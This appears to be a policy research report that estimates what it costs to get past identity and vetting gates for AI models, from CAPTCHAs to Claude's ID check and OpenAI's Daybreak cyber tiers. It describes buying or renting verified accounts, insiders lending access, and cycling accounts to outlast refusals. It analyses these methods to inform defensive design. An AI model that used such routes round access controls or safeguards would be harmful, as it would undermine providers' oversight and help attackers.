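In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check called Verified Organization, which unlocked advanced models and extra features for software developers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Developers had to show a government ID from a supported country. *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* reported that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. At that rate, one person paid to pass the check could have verified about four organisations a year.

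OpenAI has since tightened the limit to one account or organisation per person, and it may block anyone who tries to verify more, according to its *API Organization Verification*. OpenAI may also ask for a selfie. For some products it reviews the organisation's legal name, address and tax number, and it may compare them with official records. If OpenAI enforces the limit reliably, each person paid to verify can do so only once, as with World ID.

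An ID doesn't show whether someone plans to protect a computer system or attack it, and often their request doesn't either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or an attacker looking for a way in. OpenAI launched the Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 to relax some restrictions for people it had vetted, at first with automated ID checks. In April it added levels for customers who could provide further evidence that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

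In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models had been refusing many legitimate requests from defenders. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its Astra model because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests.

### What Blue and Red unlock

OpenAI limits what ordinary users can get from its models by training the models to refuse some requests and by using separate software to screen out requests that look dangerous. Blue relaxes this screening on some general models. Red relaxes it on more of them and also gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work. The table shows what OpenAI offered at each level in November 2026.

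| Models | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
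| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue gives users little more help with the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) tested how often models answered requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login or combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2% for users with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, answered 95%.

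The test measured whether the models would answer, not how skilled they were. In the standard version of a separate exploit-writing test, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6 Cyber. Much of what Red access adds is therefore fewer refusals.

So in August, a Blue account would have been worth little more than an ordinary one to a buyer who wanted help with those techniques. It would have been worth more to an attacker looking for unknown software flaws, because Blue supports that work. OpenAI's newer models may behave differently.

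### What applicants must show

OpenAI says more powerful or permissive capabilities require stronger vetting and monitoring. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an ID check and own a hardware security key. Reviewers also consider the planned work and may ask about the applicant's organisation and abilities, but OpenAI doesn't list a particular job or qualification as a requirement. Someone paid to apply could therefore meet most of the formal conditions, though they might struggle to describe a believable security project.

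OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. It has also tightened access for organisations and countries it considers high-risk, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Buyers therefore have fewer countries in which to find someone who can apply.

Red is harder to get. In August OpenAI described both levels as open to approved individuals and organisations, but it now accepts Red applications only from organisations. A few individuals may still have access as exceptions. An administrator submits the application, which covers the organisation's cybersecurity abilities and the defensive work it plans to do. The administrator must also pass an ID check and attest that the answers are true. Signing a contract with OpenAI or buying its other products doesn't guarantee approval.

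GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, requires a further approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI first offered it to a small number of customers because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. Customers who connect their own software to the model must do so from internet addresses on an approved list, so a login key that an employee gave to somebody elsewhere would not work.

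### What a hardware key prevents

OpenAI announced that from 1 September 2026 individual members would need a hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. Its help page now gives existing members until 1 October. Members without a key return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

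The device stores a passkey and uses it to create a one-time signature for each login. The signature covers the website's address, so a signature obtained by a fake login page would not work on OpenAI's site. The member also has no password to give away by mistake. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* describes the device as something no phishing email can steal.

This passkey must stay on a physical device that never releases its private key, whereas owners can copy many other passkeys. When a member registers the device, it sends signed information about its hardware model so that OpenAI can confirm it is suitable. The requirement stops a dishonest member from selling copies of the passkey to multiple buyers.

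The member can still lend the device. OpenAI requires two secure ways to sign in, so a member who lent one key could keep another and might later lock the borrower out. The borrower would face the same uncertainty as someone who buys a World ID that the seller can reset. The member could also keep both keys, log in normally and type the buyer's requests.

Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* says that a thief could steal a member's session, the data that keeps a computer logged in, if the key isn't required for every request. But requiring it every time would prevent members from fully automating their work. Forrester also warns that hardware keys may be unavailable in some countries, which would exclude honest researchers there.

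The hardware requirement covers individual members, while organisations follow a separate process. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the requirement, organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing. Because individuals can no longer apply for Red, the requirement now mainly protects Blue accounts, and the security of Red accounts depends more on each organisation's own systems.

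Hardware keys still help against attackers who would rather steal a vetted account than pay for one. A thief who takes over an account gets its owner's access without being vetted. When keys make theft difficult, the attacker has to find a vetted user willing to help.

### When the seller is an employee

There is no known published price for access to Blue or Red. That doesn't prove nobody sells it, because an employee who takes money for access has little reason to advertise on a public website. Without a published price, any estimate has to be based on what the seller would risk.

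An employee of a security company could lose a job, a professional reputation and future work that depends on other people's trust. In an invented example, an employee expects to lose $300,000 in future pay if caught and puts the chance of being caught at 10%. The expected loss is $30,000, not counting the risk of prison, so a lower fee would be a bad deal even for someone with no moral objection. That expected loss is 600 times the cheapest advertised price of a Claude account.

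The buyer must also find such a person without being exposed. Suppose each person the buyer approaches accepts with probability *a* and reports the offer with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. If their decisions are independent, then

**chance of finding a seller before anyone reports the offer = a / (a + r)**

If one employee in a thousand would accept and one in ten would report the offer, the chance of finding a seller before being reported is about 1%. It rises to 98% in a village where half the people would accept and one in a hundred would report it. These rates are invented too, but they show how finding a seller could become harder than paying one.

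Real buyers would choose which employees to approach. They could look for people with debts or grievances, or get their own person hired, as North Korea has done with IT workers using rented identities. Some employees might help a friend for free.

An employee of an approved organisation can help in two ways, each with different risks for the buyer. If the employee hands over a login, the buyer can work in private, but unfamiliar devices or locations may reveal the buyer. If the employee runs the requests, the approved person is using their own work computer, so even an hourly face check would find nothing wrong. But the buyer then has to reveal the plan to a security professional. Unlike a villager who never sees the requests, the professional may recognise a crime and refuse, demand more money or go to the police.

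OpenAI's contract gives companies a strong reason to control how their staff use its models. OpenAI's published terms for organisations make the customer responsible for everything done with its approved accounts. Customers may not share or sell access to outsiders without written consent, and must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect unauthorised use. If outsiders win damages because of use that breaks these terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that can't legally accept this last condition are exempt from it.

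These terms would deter an established company far more than a shell company with nothing to lose. They also put the financial risk on the employer, while a dishonest employee would keep the fee. The employer can reduce that risk by giving access to fewer people, since OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default and lets administrators turn it on for particular staff or projects.

OpenAI's partner programme also lets approved security firms use its models on behalf of customers. The firm's trained staff operate the models and the customer receives the result, so a company that needs its network tested can hire a partner without passing OpenAI's vetting itself. The partner then has to establish that the customer owns the network or has permission to test it. If the customer lies convincingly, an honest partner could end up helping an attacker.

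### Anthropic's choice of partners

Anthropic has restricted access to its strongest cyber-capable models more tightly than OpenAI has. Jain, an analyst quoted on longform.social in May 2026, said that only a small set of organisations could use Mythos, a Claude model with strong offensive abilities. Jain, who is an outsider to Anthropic, attributed this to the risk of misuse and to American national security concerns. The policy may have changed since May.

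When a company picks its own partners, a buyer must find someone who already has access through a partner, as an employee or contractor, rather than pay someone to fill in an application. OpenAI's terms for government work allow contractors and security vendors to use its models within the approved project, so the people with access may work for several employers.

Having fewer partners doesn't always mean that fewer people could sell access, so the number of approved organisations is a poor measure of the risk from insiders. If 50 partners each gave access to 100 people, 5,000 people could misuse it, compared with 1,000 if a company vetted 1,000 researchers individually. However, partners may supervise their staff better than OpenAI can supervise a researcher working alone.

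Choosing partners also leaves out many defenders, such as independent researchers and small companies that maintain widely used software. OpenAI argues that broad access for defenders is worth some risk because attackers will soon have similar tools. However, OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic's approach with GPT-6 Cyber.

### Monitoring after approval

OpenAI continues to monitor approved users. Automated software looks for suspicious activity and can block a request, slow it down or send it to another model. In the GPT-5.5 version of the programme, OpenAI still blocked vetted users' requests for help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI may also ask approved organisations for more information. It acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the programme's checks will not prevent all misuse.

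Monitoring is hard for the same reason that OpenAI created the programme: a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whoever owns the code. But OpenAI knows more about an approved organisation than about an ordinary customer. If a company said it would test its own payment software and then asked for ways into a water utility's control system, OpenAI would have good reason to investigate. Such a mismatch would be harder to spot at a consultancy that tests a different client's network every week, where an employee could slip in a request for someone else.

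Some customers have a Zero Data Retention agreement, which limits what OpenAI keeps of their requests and the models' answers. To use GPT-6 Cyber under such an agreement, they must also set up Private Safety Processing for their software projects. This is presumably meant to let OpenAI check for misuse without storing the data in the usual way.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set for it, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This should make the model less likely to attack a system that nobody asked it to test. It does less to stop a dishonest researcher, who can falsely claim permission to test the target.

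OpenAI can also withdraw access. Individual members who remove their hardware key may lose approval and have to pass the ID check again. OpenAI has removed some Blue accounts from the programme because of a technical error in its verification process, and asked their holders to reapply. It doesn't state on its help page how many accounts it removed or whether the error had let in anyone who should have failed. Anyone who had paid a stranger to pass the original check would have had to find that person again or use someone else.

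## What getting past each gate costs, compared

Getting past a verification gate costs between a hundredth of a cent, for a CAPTCHA, and more than $50,000, for about three years' use of an American's name. The table compares the nine cases. An empty cell means nobody has published a measurement.

| Gate | What was checked | Price per pass | Can one person be used repeatedly? | Account life | How the market adapted | Evidence |
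|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Presence | $0.0001–$0.005 | Yes, thousands of times a day | | Workers learned new puzzles in weeks; software now solves easy ones | Strong: repeated test purchases |
| Phone code | Control of a number | $0.08 (Russia) to $4.93 (Japan) | Yes, with new numbers | About 26 days for Google accounts in 2014 | Sellers switched phone companies and used physical SIM cards | Strong: daily price index and test purchases |
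| World ID | A unique iris | $30 or less | Once, unless the seller resets the ID | | Sales allegedly continued after new face checks | Fair: asking prices, a few hundred confirmed transfers, arrests |
| Delivery account | Right to work, then repeated selfies | £70–£100 a week | Yes, at every selfie | | Rentals reportedly recovered within weeks of each crackdown | Fair: undercover reporting, all before daily checks |
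| Game account | An adult's ID, sometimes a face | About $5 for two hours | Yes, at every face check | | Sellers rented by the hour; more children borrowed from relatives | Fair: press reports and surveys |
| American remote job | Documents, interview, payroll details, sometimes a drug test | $3,450–$51,397 per lender in one case | Yes, for several employers | Schemes ran from 13 months to over four years | Smaller laptop farms, more paid helpers | Strong for prosecuted cases |
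| Claude's identity check | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie | About $50–$63; up to $125 in one report | No published limit | | Paid stand-ins appeared within two months of widespread checks in Russia | Weak: asking prices only |
| Claude through a reseller | Nothing about the customer | No pass; $0.14 per $1 of usage | One pass serves many customers | | New accounts replace banned ones, reportedly within hours | Fair on prices, weak on the supply of accounts |
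| OpenAI's Daybreak | ID, hardware key and planned work; for Red, the organisation | | No, under OpenAI's one-per-person rule for ID checks | | | No known sales |

The Claude price is less certain than the earlier reports suggested, because two outlets citing the same Telegram channel, Baza, gave different figures. Life.ru put it at 4,000 to 5,000 roubles. CNews, a Russian technology site, put it at 5,000 to 10,000 roubles ($63 to $125 at 80 roubles to the dollar) in *В России расцвел хитрый бизнес* (2026). CNews also wrote that intermediaries split the payment with the workers who show their documents, whereas Life.ru described the workers' fee as small.

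The prices in the table cover different things. A CAPTCHA price covers one answer, while a courier's weekly rent includes the owner's help with later selfies, so cost per day of use is a fairer comparison. A phone-verified Google account cost at most two cents a day in 2014. A child who rented a game account for 90 minutes a day would have paid nearly $4, and a British courier pays £10 to £14 a day. A North Korean programmer earning a hypothetical $5,000 a month would have paid about $28 a day for an American's freelance account and a hosted laptop. A verified Claude account could fall almost anywhere in that range, because nobody has measured how long one lasts.

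The evidence is best for the gates that are cheapest to get past, because researchers can afford to test them. A thousand CAPTCHA solutions cost a few dollars, and researchers don't have to use them on a real site. A thousand verified Claude accounts would cost about $50,000, and buying them would mean paying intermediaries to put a thousand people's names on accounts those people don't control.

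### Why the prices differ

A CAPTCHA worker sells a few seconds at a time and can sell the next few to someone else. The F5 employee who tried the job could have earned $1.92 in an eight-hour day, or two cents in five minutes. Claude's identity check also takes about five minutes, but a pass costs at least $50, about 2,500 times as much. The worker's time accounts for almost none of that price. The rest must pay for finding someone with a suitable passport, the intermediary's profit and, in the Indonesian case, the account itself.

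Competition could reduce that price, as it did for solving CAPTCHAs, where the price per thousand fell from about $10 in 2006 to as little as $1 in 2010. Claude's check had been widespread in Russia for less than two months when Baza reported its prices, so competition may not have lowered them much yet.

The price can fall further if the same person can take the check more than once. If Anthropic set no limit and its software didn't detect repeat faces, one person could pass 96 times in an eight-hour day, and ten people could verify 20,000 accounts in about 21 working days. If each person could verify only one account, 20,000 accounts would require 20,000 people.

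Phone codes fall between these two cases, because one person can supply many of them but has to keep paying for new numbers. University of Cambridge researchers report that sellers keep millions of verifications available for the United States and Britain, so they could easily fill an order for 20,000.

Some gates check identity once, while delivery and game companies check again later. People who want to get past these companies' checks therefore usually rent an account, and the rent also pays for the owner to be available for later checks.

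The seller's legal risk also varies. Nobody has reported the arrest of a CAPTCHA worker, and a villager in Sumatra has little reason to fear American prosecutors. Alexander Travis, the soldier who lent his name to a North Korean worker, got a year in prison. Lenders like Travis received far more than people who sell a single pass, but they provided months or years of help, and the jobs paid well. The court records don't show how much of their pay compensated them for risk. One of Travis's co-defendants accepted as little as $3,450, which suggests that the risk of prison doesn't raise the price much when sellers are unaware of it or don't take it seriously.

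### The bargain hunter

The examples below calculate cost per user per day as *p* / (*s* × *L* × *k*). The price per pass, *p*, is $50, the lowest advertised price for a Claude account that Antipov reported. The examples assume that 80% of accounts work (*s*) and that a working account lasts 30 days (*L*), but both figures are invented because nobody has tested either.

A bargain hunter wants Claude for everyday programming and shares an account to save money. Each working account costs $50 / 0.8, or $62.50. Ten people who share one for 30 days each pay $6.25, or 21 cents a day. If they also split a $200 Max subscription, each person pays $26.25 for the month, 24% of it for getting past the identity check. If the account survives a second month, each person pays only the $20 share of the subscription that month.

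Losing the account early costs more than the formula suggests, because the group also loses the subscription. If Anthropic closed the account after three days and refunded nothing, the group would have spent $262.50 on three days of Claude, or $8.75 per person per day.

Someone looking for the lowest price could instead use a proxy reseller. If the reseller charges one yuan per dollar of usage, $26.25 buys about $184 of usage. Sharing a subscription with friends is cheaper only if each person's tenth provides more than that amount. The reseller also takes on the risk of losing accounts, and the customer doesn't need a passport or a villager to pass the identity check.

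But part of the reseller's price is hidden. Qian explains that reusing the stored text of a long conversation is nearly free, but Claude can't do this when a reseller keeps switching between accounts, so the customer pays the full rate for the same text again. Short account lives can therefore make Claude more expensive for a reseller's customers even when the advertised price stays the same. Some Chinese developers also warn that resellers could use leaked conversations for fraud or blackmail.

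For this buyer, the identity check adds at most a few dollars a month, unless accounts close quickly. That may put off someone who is only curious about Claude, but probably not a programmer who uses it every day.

### The distillation operation

A distillation operation may need as many accounts as the proxy network Anthropic reported, which ran more than 20,000 at once. Buying 20,000 accounts costs $2,000 at ten cents each, or $1 million at $50 each. If only 80% of purchased accounts work, getting 20,000 working ones costs $2,500 or $1.25 million.

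Ten cents is the average price of a phone code for X or Instagram. It stands in for the price of passing a phone-only check because no price has been published for a code that opens a Claude account. The $50 figure is a retail price, and a large buyer might pay much less. In 2011, for example, the shop that sold webmail accounts charged 10 to 20 times what it offered the freelancers who made them. A company that recruited villagers directly might pay $6 each, the value of the free shares in the unconfirmed Indonesian story. At that price, 20,000 passes would cost $120,000, plus travel and staff. Limiting each person to one account would push the price back up as buyers ran out of the cheapest sellers.

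The operation can also save money by using fewer accounts more heavily. It wants answers rather than days of access, so the useful measure is

**cost per answer = p / (s × n)**

where *n* is the number of answers an account provides before it closes. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account. If every account had cost $62.50, the identity check would have added 5.4 cents to each answer and about $1.56 million to the whole campaign. The accounts linked to Moonshot averaged more than 3,400 exchanges. At that rate, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would have needed about 8,500 accounts, costing $530,000.

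If each account had handled 260 exchanges a day, ten times the actual average, for all 45 days of the campaign, about 2,460 accounts costing $154,000 would have been enough. But an account that sends 260 requests a day looks more automated. If tripling an account's traffic cuts its life to a third, *n* stays the same and the company saves nothing.

The check could therefore add from about $150,000 to more than $1.5 million to the cost of a campaign of this size, depending mostly on how heavily the company can use each account before Anthropic notices. A large technology company could afford either sum. A small one might decide that the answers aren't worth the price, or buy them from a reseller who has already collected them.

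### The attacker

Someone planning a single cyberattack may need only one account, which costs $62.50 on average under the same assumptions. Four buyers in five would pay $50, and the rest would have to buy again.

An identity check adds the same cost to every account, whatever the account is for, so it falls most heavily on spam, distillation and other activities that need many accounts. If a company replaces a check that costs ten cents to get past with one that costs $50, an operation with 20,000 accounts pays $998,000 more, while an attacker who could do great damage with one account pays $49.90 more.

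The attacker also takes risks. Buying an account means contacting a seller, who may be a fraudster or a police informant, and leaving a payment record. An attacker who uses a proxy reseller doesn't need a verified account, but the reseller can read every request.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, gives some idea of what the attack itself might cost. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, whereas the institute's earlier test networks contained a weak route for models to find. The fictional company did sensitive commercial research and had separate corporate, management and research systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A security company helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security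 Centre helped review its design.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. The institute told it to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research division and gave no further guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
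| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks.

A verified account priced at $62.50 would raise the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack by 37%, to $230.50. In the fastest run, the account would have cost more than the computing. Both totals are small compared with what criminals can earn from breaking into a company.

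However, nobody could have bought that attack for $230.50. The $50 price is for a Claude account, while the institute tested OpenAI's models. It also switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users.

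Other limits of the test mean that its results may understate what the models can do. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could each improve them. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### What the safeguards add to the price

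An ordinary account comes with the safeguards on. OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users, so paying $50 for someone's passport and selfie would not give the buyer access to what the institute tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

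An attacker can need several accounts instead of one if refusals lead to account closures. In a hypothetical example, an attack requires ten answers that the safeguards are meant to block, and each attempt succeeds 8.5% of the time. The attacker would need about 118 attempts, of which 108 would be refused. If OpenAI closed the account after one refusal in ten, the attacker would go through about 12 accounts, which would cost $750 at $62.50 each.

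The example treats each attempt as independent, which is unrealistic. An attacker who finds a working trick may be able to use it ten times in a row, and a request that fails once may fail every time. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so later attempts could be harder than the first. Still, the example shows how monitoring forces the attacker to replace accounts, while the identity check makes each replacement more expensive. Under a rule of one account per person, the attacker would also need 12 different people to pass the check.

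### Changing the price and the account life

In the next table, the price per pass and the account life vary, while the share of working accounts stays at 80%. The bargain hunter shares with nine others, the distillation operation keeps 20,000 accounts running for 30 days, and the attacker needs 15.4 hours, the median time in the institute's test. The figures cover only the cost of getting past the gate.

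| Price per pass | Account life | Bargain hunter, per month | Distillation operation | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 30 days | $0.01 | $2,500 | $0.13 |
| $50 | 30 days | $6.25 | $1.25 million | $62.50 |
| $125 | 30 days | $15.63 | $3.13 million | $156.25 |
| $500 | 30 days | $62.50 | $12.5 million | $625 |
| $50 | 3 days | $62.50 | $12.5 million | $62.50 |
| $50 | 1 day | $187.50 | $37.5 million | $62.50 |
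| $50 | 6 hours | $750 | $150 million | $187.50 |

For the bargain hunter and the distillation operation, a tenfold rise in price has the same effect as cutting account life to a tenth. The same price rise brings the attacker's bill to $625, but closing accounts after three days instead of 30 changes nothing for the attacker, because the attack is over within a day.

A longer account life is worth paying for only up to the length of the job. The bargain hunter wants Claude indefinitely, so every extra month helps. A 45-day distillation campaign gains nothing from accounts that would last a year. A shorter account life would affect an attacker who needs 15.4 hours only if the provider closed accounts within hours. Even if each account lasted just six hours, the attacker would need only three, assuming each new one could continue where the last one stopped.

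How long an account will last is also far less certain than the price. Reported prices for passing Claude's check range from $50 to $125, a factor of 2.5, while Chinese users report that some Claude accounts closed within a minute and others lasted for years. For anyone who needs continuing access, how long the account lasts matters much more than whether an intermediary charges 4,000 or 10,000 roubles.

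The share of accounts that work affects what all three buyers pay. If $50 Claude accounts worked only 21% of the time, the rate for one large seller's Facebook phone codes, and sellers gave no refunds, a working account would cost $238 instead of $62.50. Catching more paid stand-ins during the check therefore raises the attacker's costs as well as the bulk buyer's, unlike closing accounts a few days later.

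The rows with short account lives probably understate what bulk buyers would pay. If accounts lasted three days, the distillation operation would need 200,000 working accounts in a month and have to buy 250,000. Under a one-account rule, it would need 250,000 people willing to take the check. The last of them would be unlikely to accept the same fee as the first, whereas an attacker who needs only one person can hire whoever charges the least.

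As models get faster, how long an account lasts matters even less to the attacker. If OpenAI had closed accounts after one day, someone using GPT-6 Astra at its median speed would have needed two accounts to finish the institute's test. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median time by almost two-thirds, so one account would have been enough.

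## What the prices imply for tiered access

An identity check adds far more to the cost of 20,000 accounts than to the cost of one, so it is a better defence against resellers and spammers than against a lone attacker. But companies also check identity to keep a record of who used a model, and to give trusted people capabilities that they withhold from everyone else.

### The case for checking identity

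In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to stop. A provider that looks only at the text has to answer both people or refuse both. Wybitul proposes refusing such questions by default and answering them for people with suitable credentials. An ID check would be enough for moderately risky topics, while the riskiest would require an existing professional certificate, for example in biosafety.

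The burden on users looks small. Wybitul puts the cost of an ID check at under $2 per person, and estimates from Claude usage data that a rule covering every question about pathogens would slow 0.85% of queries. If the provider asks for verification only where it now refuses, honest users are no worse off, because those who skip the check get the same refusal they would get today.

Security professionals have the most to gain from tiered access. *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use AI tools that developers have denied to defenders. A developer can avoid this by giving access to a few chosen partners, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that the benefit then depends on one company's private choices. OpenAI's programme has verified thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and those with the highest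 level of access get far fewer refusals.

Wybitul's argument that relaxing refusals need not hurt safety depends on the checks deterring nearly all adversaries. An ID check doesn't deter that many if a stranger will pass it for $50, but requiring a biosafety certificate might, since a certificate holder who passed the check for someone else would risk their career.

Advocates also expect identity checks to deter casual misuse, and China's gaming limits offer some support for this. Fewer high-school students under 18 played at all, even though renting an adult's account for two hours cost only about $5. The law and parents may explain much of this, but evidently many people who could get around an identity check don't bother.

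The record that an identity check leaves is of limited use to investigators. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects the check to help Anthropic link users and track their activity. In the North Korean cases, however, investigators used payments, messages and a shared internet address to get from the American helper to the worker abroad. An identity document gives police someone to question, which helps much more if that person lives in New Jersey and knows the buyer than if they are a villager in Sumatra who met a trader once.

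### The case against

Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users and creates a profitable market for anyone who can get them in. The cases support this, since people sold access in eight of the nine markets and only OpenAI's vetted security programme has no known sales. Qian adds that a terrorist could use the same middlemen as a programmer who wants cheap Claude. This objection is serious for any capability that does great damage in a single use, but weaker for checks meant to limit spam or distillation, where a higher price per account reduces how much abuse is worthwhile.

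Identity checks mostly exclude honest people. A criminal can treat $50 as a business expense, while a researcher with the wrong passport may be unwilling to use a stranger's name. The Russian passport holders abroad who lost their Claude accounts may be among the honest people excluded. Wybitul recognises that professional certificates don't exist everywhere and suggests reviewing some applicants by hand. Forrester expects other users to leave for providers that don't ask for ID, or to run models on their own computers, where no provider can watch for misuse.

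Checking identity also creates data that someone can steal. Criminals have sold a person's details, documents and video selfie together for $12, and Chinese police arrested a gang suspected of registering game accounts with more than 10,000 stolen identities. Qian warns that faces collected to pass Claude's check could later be used to open fraudulent bank accounts or support false employment records. Wybitul adds that a provider that links legal names to sensitive questions has built a tool for surveillance. Providers can reduce both risks by deleting images early, but this leaves investigators with less evidence.

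Strong evidence supports the last objection, that a provider may trust a verified account too much. The *Honor of Kings* account registered to a 60-year-old had passed 17 face checks, and Tencent still couldn't tell who was playing. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 let AI agents through when they used a Google account with a long history of use. Employers gave North Korean programmers access to their systems for years. If a provider watches verified users less closely, a bought account becomes more useful to an attacker than an unverified one.

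A provider can avoid this mistake by monitoring more closely as it grants more access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes this approach and, for the most capable systems, calls for identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access.

### Customer checks for computing providers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed identity checks at an earlier stage, when a company rents the chips to train a model. They suggested starting with customers who use as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. The provider would identify the company, its directors and its ultimate owners, ask what the computing is for, and report high-risk customers to the government.

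Paying a villager to pass this check is of little use, because a villager can't plausibly order $50 million of computing. Egan and Heim worry instead about shell companies and about customers who split a large project among several providers to stay below the threshold. Bank customers similarly split up their payments when banks had to report transactions above $10,000, and Congress later made that a crime. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. AI companies could likewise ignore their rules until one of them is penalized.

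The U.S. government proposed a broader version. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and their owners, keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. According to Lawfare, the companies would also have had to report details of large AI training runs, and the government could have forced them to close a malicious customer's account. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business group, called customer checks "costly, burdensome" and asked the government to revise or rescind the order behind the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

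In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead issued a rule on exports of advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop customers from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely.

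To comply, a data centre has to learn who owns its corporate customers, which a selfie doesn't reveal. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it's too early to judge whether it works. It regulates large amounts of computing power and gives Anthropic no new way to find out who is using a bought Claude account.

### Seven ways to change the price

AI companies and governments can make bought access more expensive in several ways. The table shows how each affects the cost per user per day, which is *p* / (*s* × *L* × *k*), where *p* is the price per pass, *s* the share of accounts that work, *L* the account life and *k* the number of people sharing each account.

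| Design choice | Effect on the buyer's cost | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| One-account rule | Raises *p* for bulk buyers as cheap sellers run out | The provider must compare faces or documents; nobody can keep separate work and private accounts |
| Repeated checks | Adds a fee for each selfie; shortens *L* if the seller is out of reach | Time, and more chances of a wrongful rejection |
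| Usage cap per person | Lowers *k* and the number of answers per account | Heavy users run out |
| Deposit | Adds the forfeited sum to *p* | Ties up money; wrongly banned users may lose it |
| Liability for lending | Raises *p*, and the buyer's risk of exposure | May punish people who didn't understand the deal |
| Vetting of purpose | Raises *p*; lowers *s* if reviewers later reject bought accounts | Delay, disclosure of plans, exclusion of people without an employer |
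| Monitoring across accounts | Shortens *L* for whole networks | Less privacy; suspicion of people who share an office or a network |

A **one-account rule** matters because bulk buyers otherwise spread one expense over several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out how much this saves them. Suppose a resource such as a phone number costs *K* and can support *m* accounts, and each account also has its own cost, *c*. An honest user with one account pays *K* + *c*. Someone who fills every number to its limit pays only *K*/*m* + *c* per account. A company that assumes everyone pays the honest user's price therefore overestimates an attacker's costs by a factor of up to

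**(K + c) / (K/m + c)**

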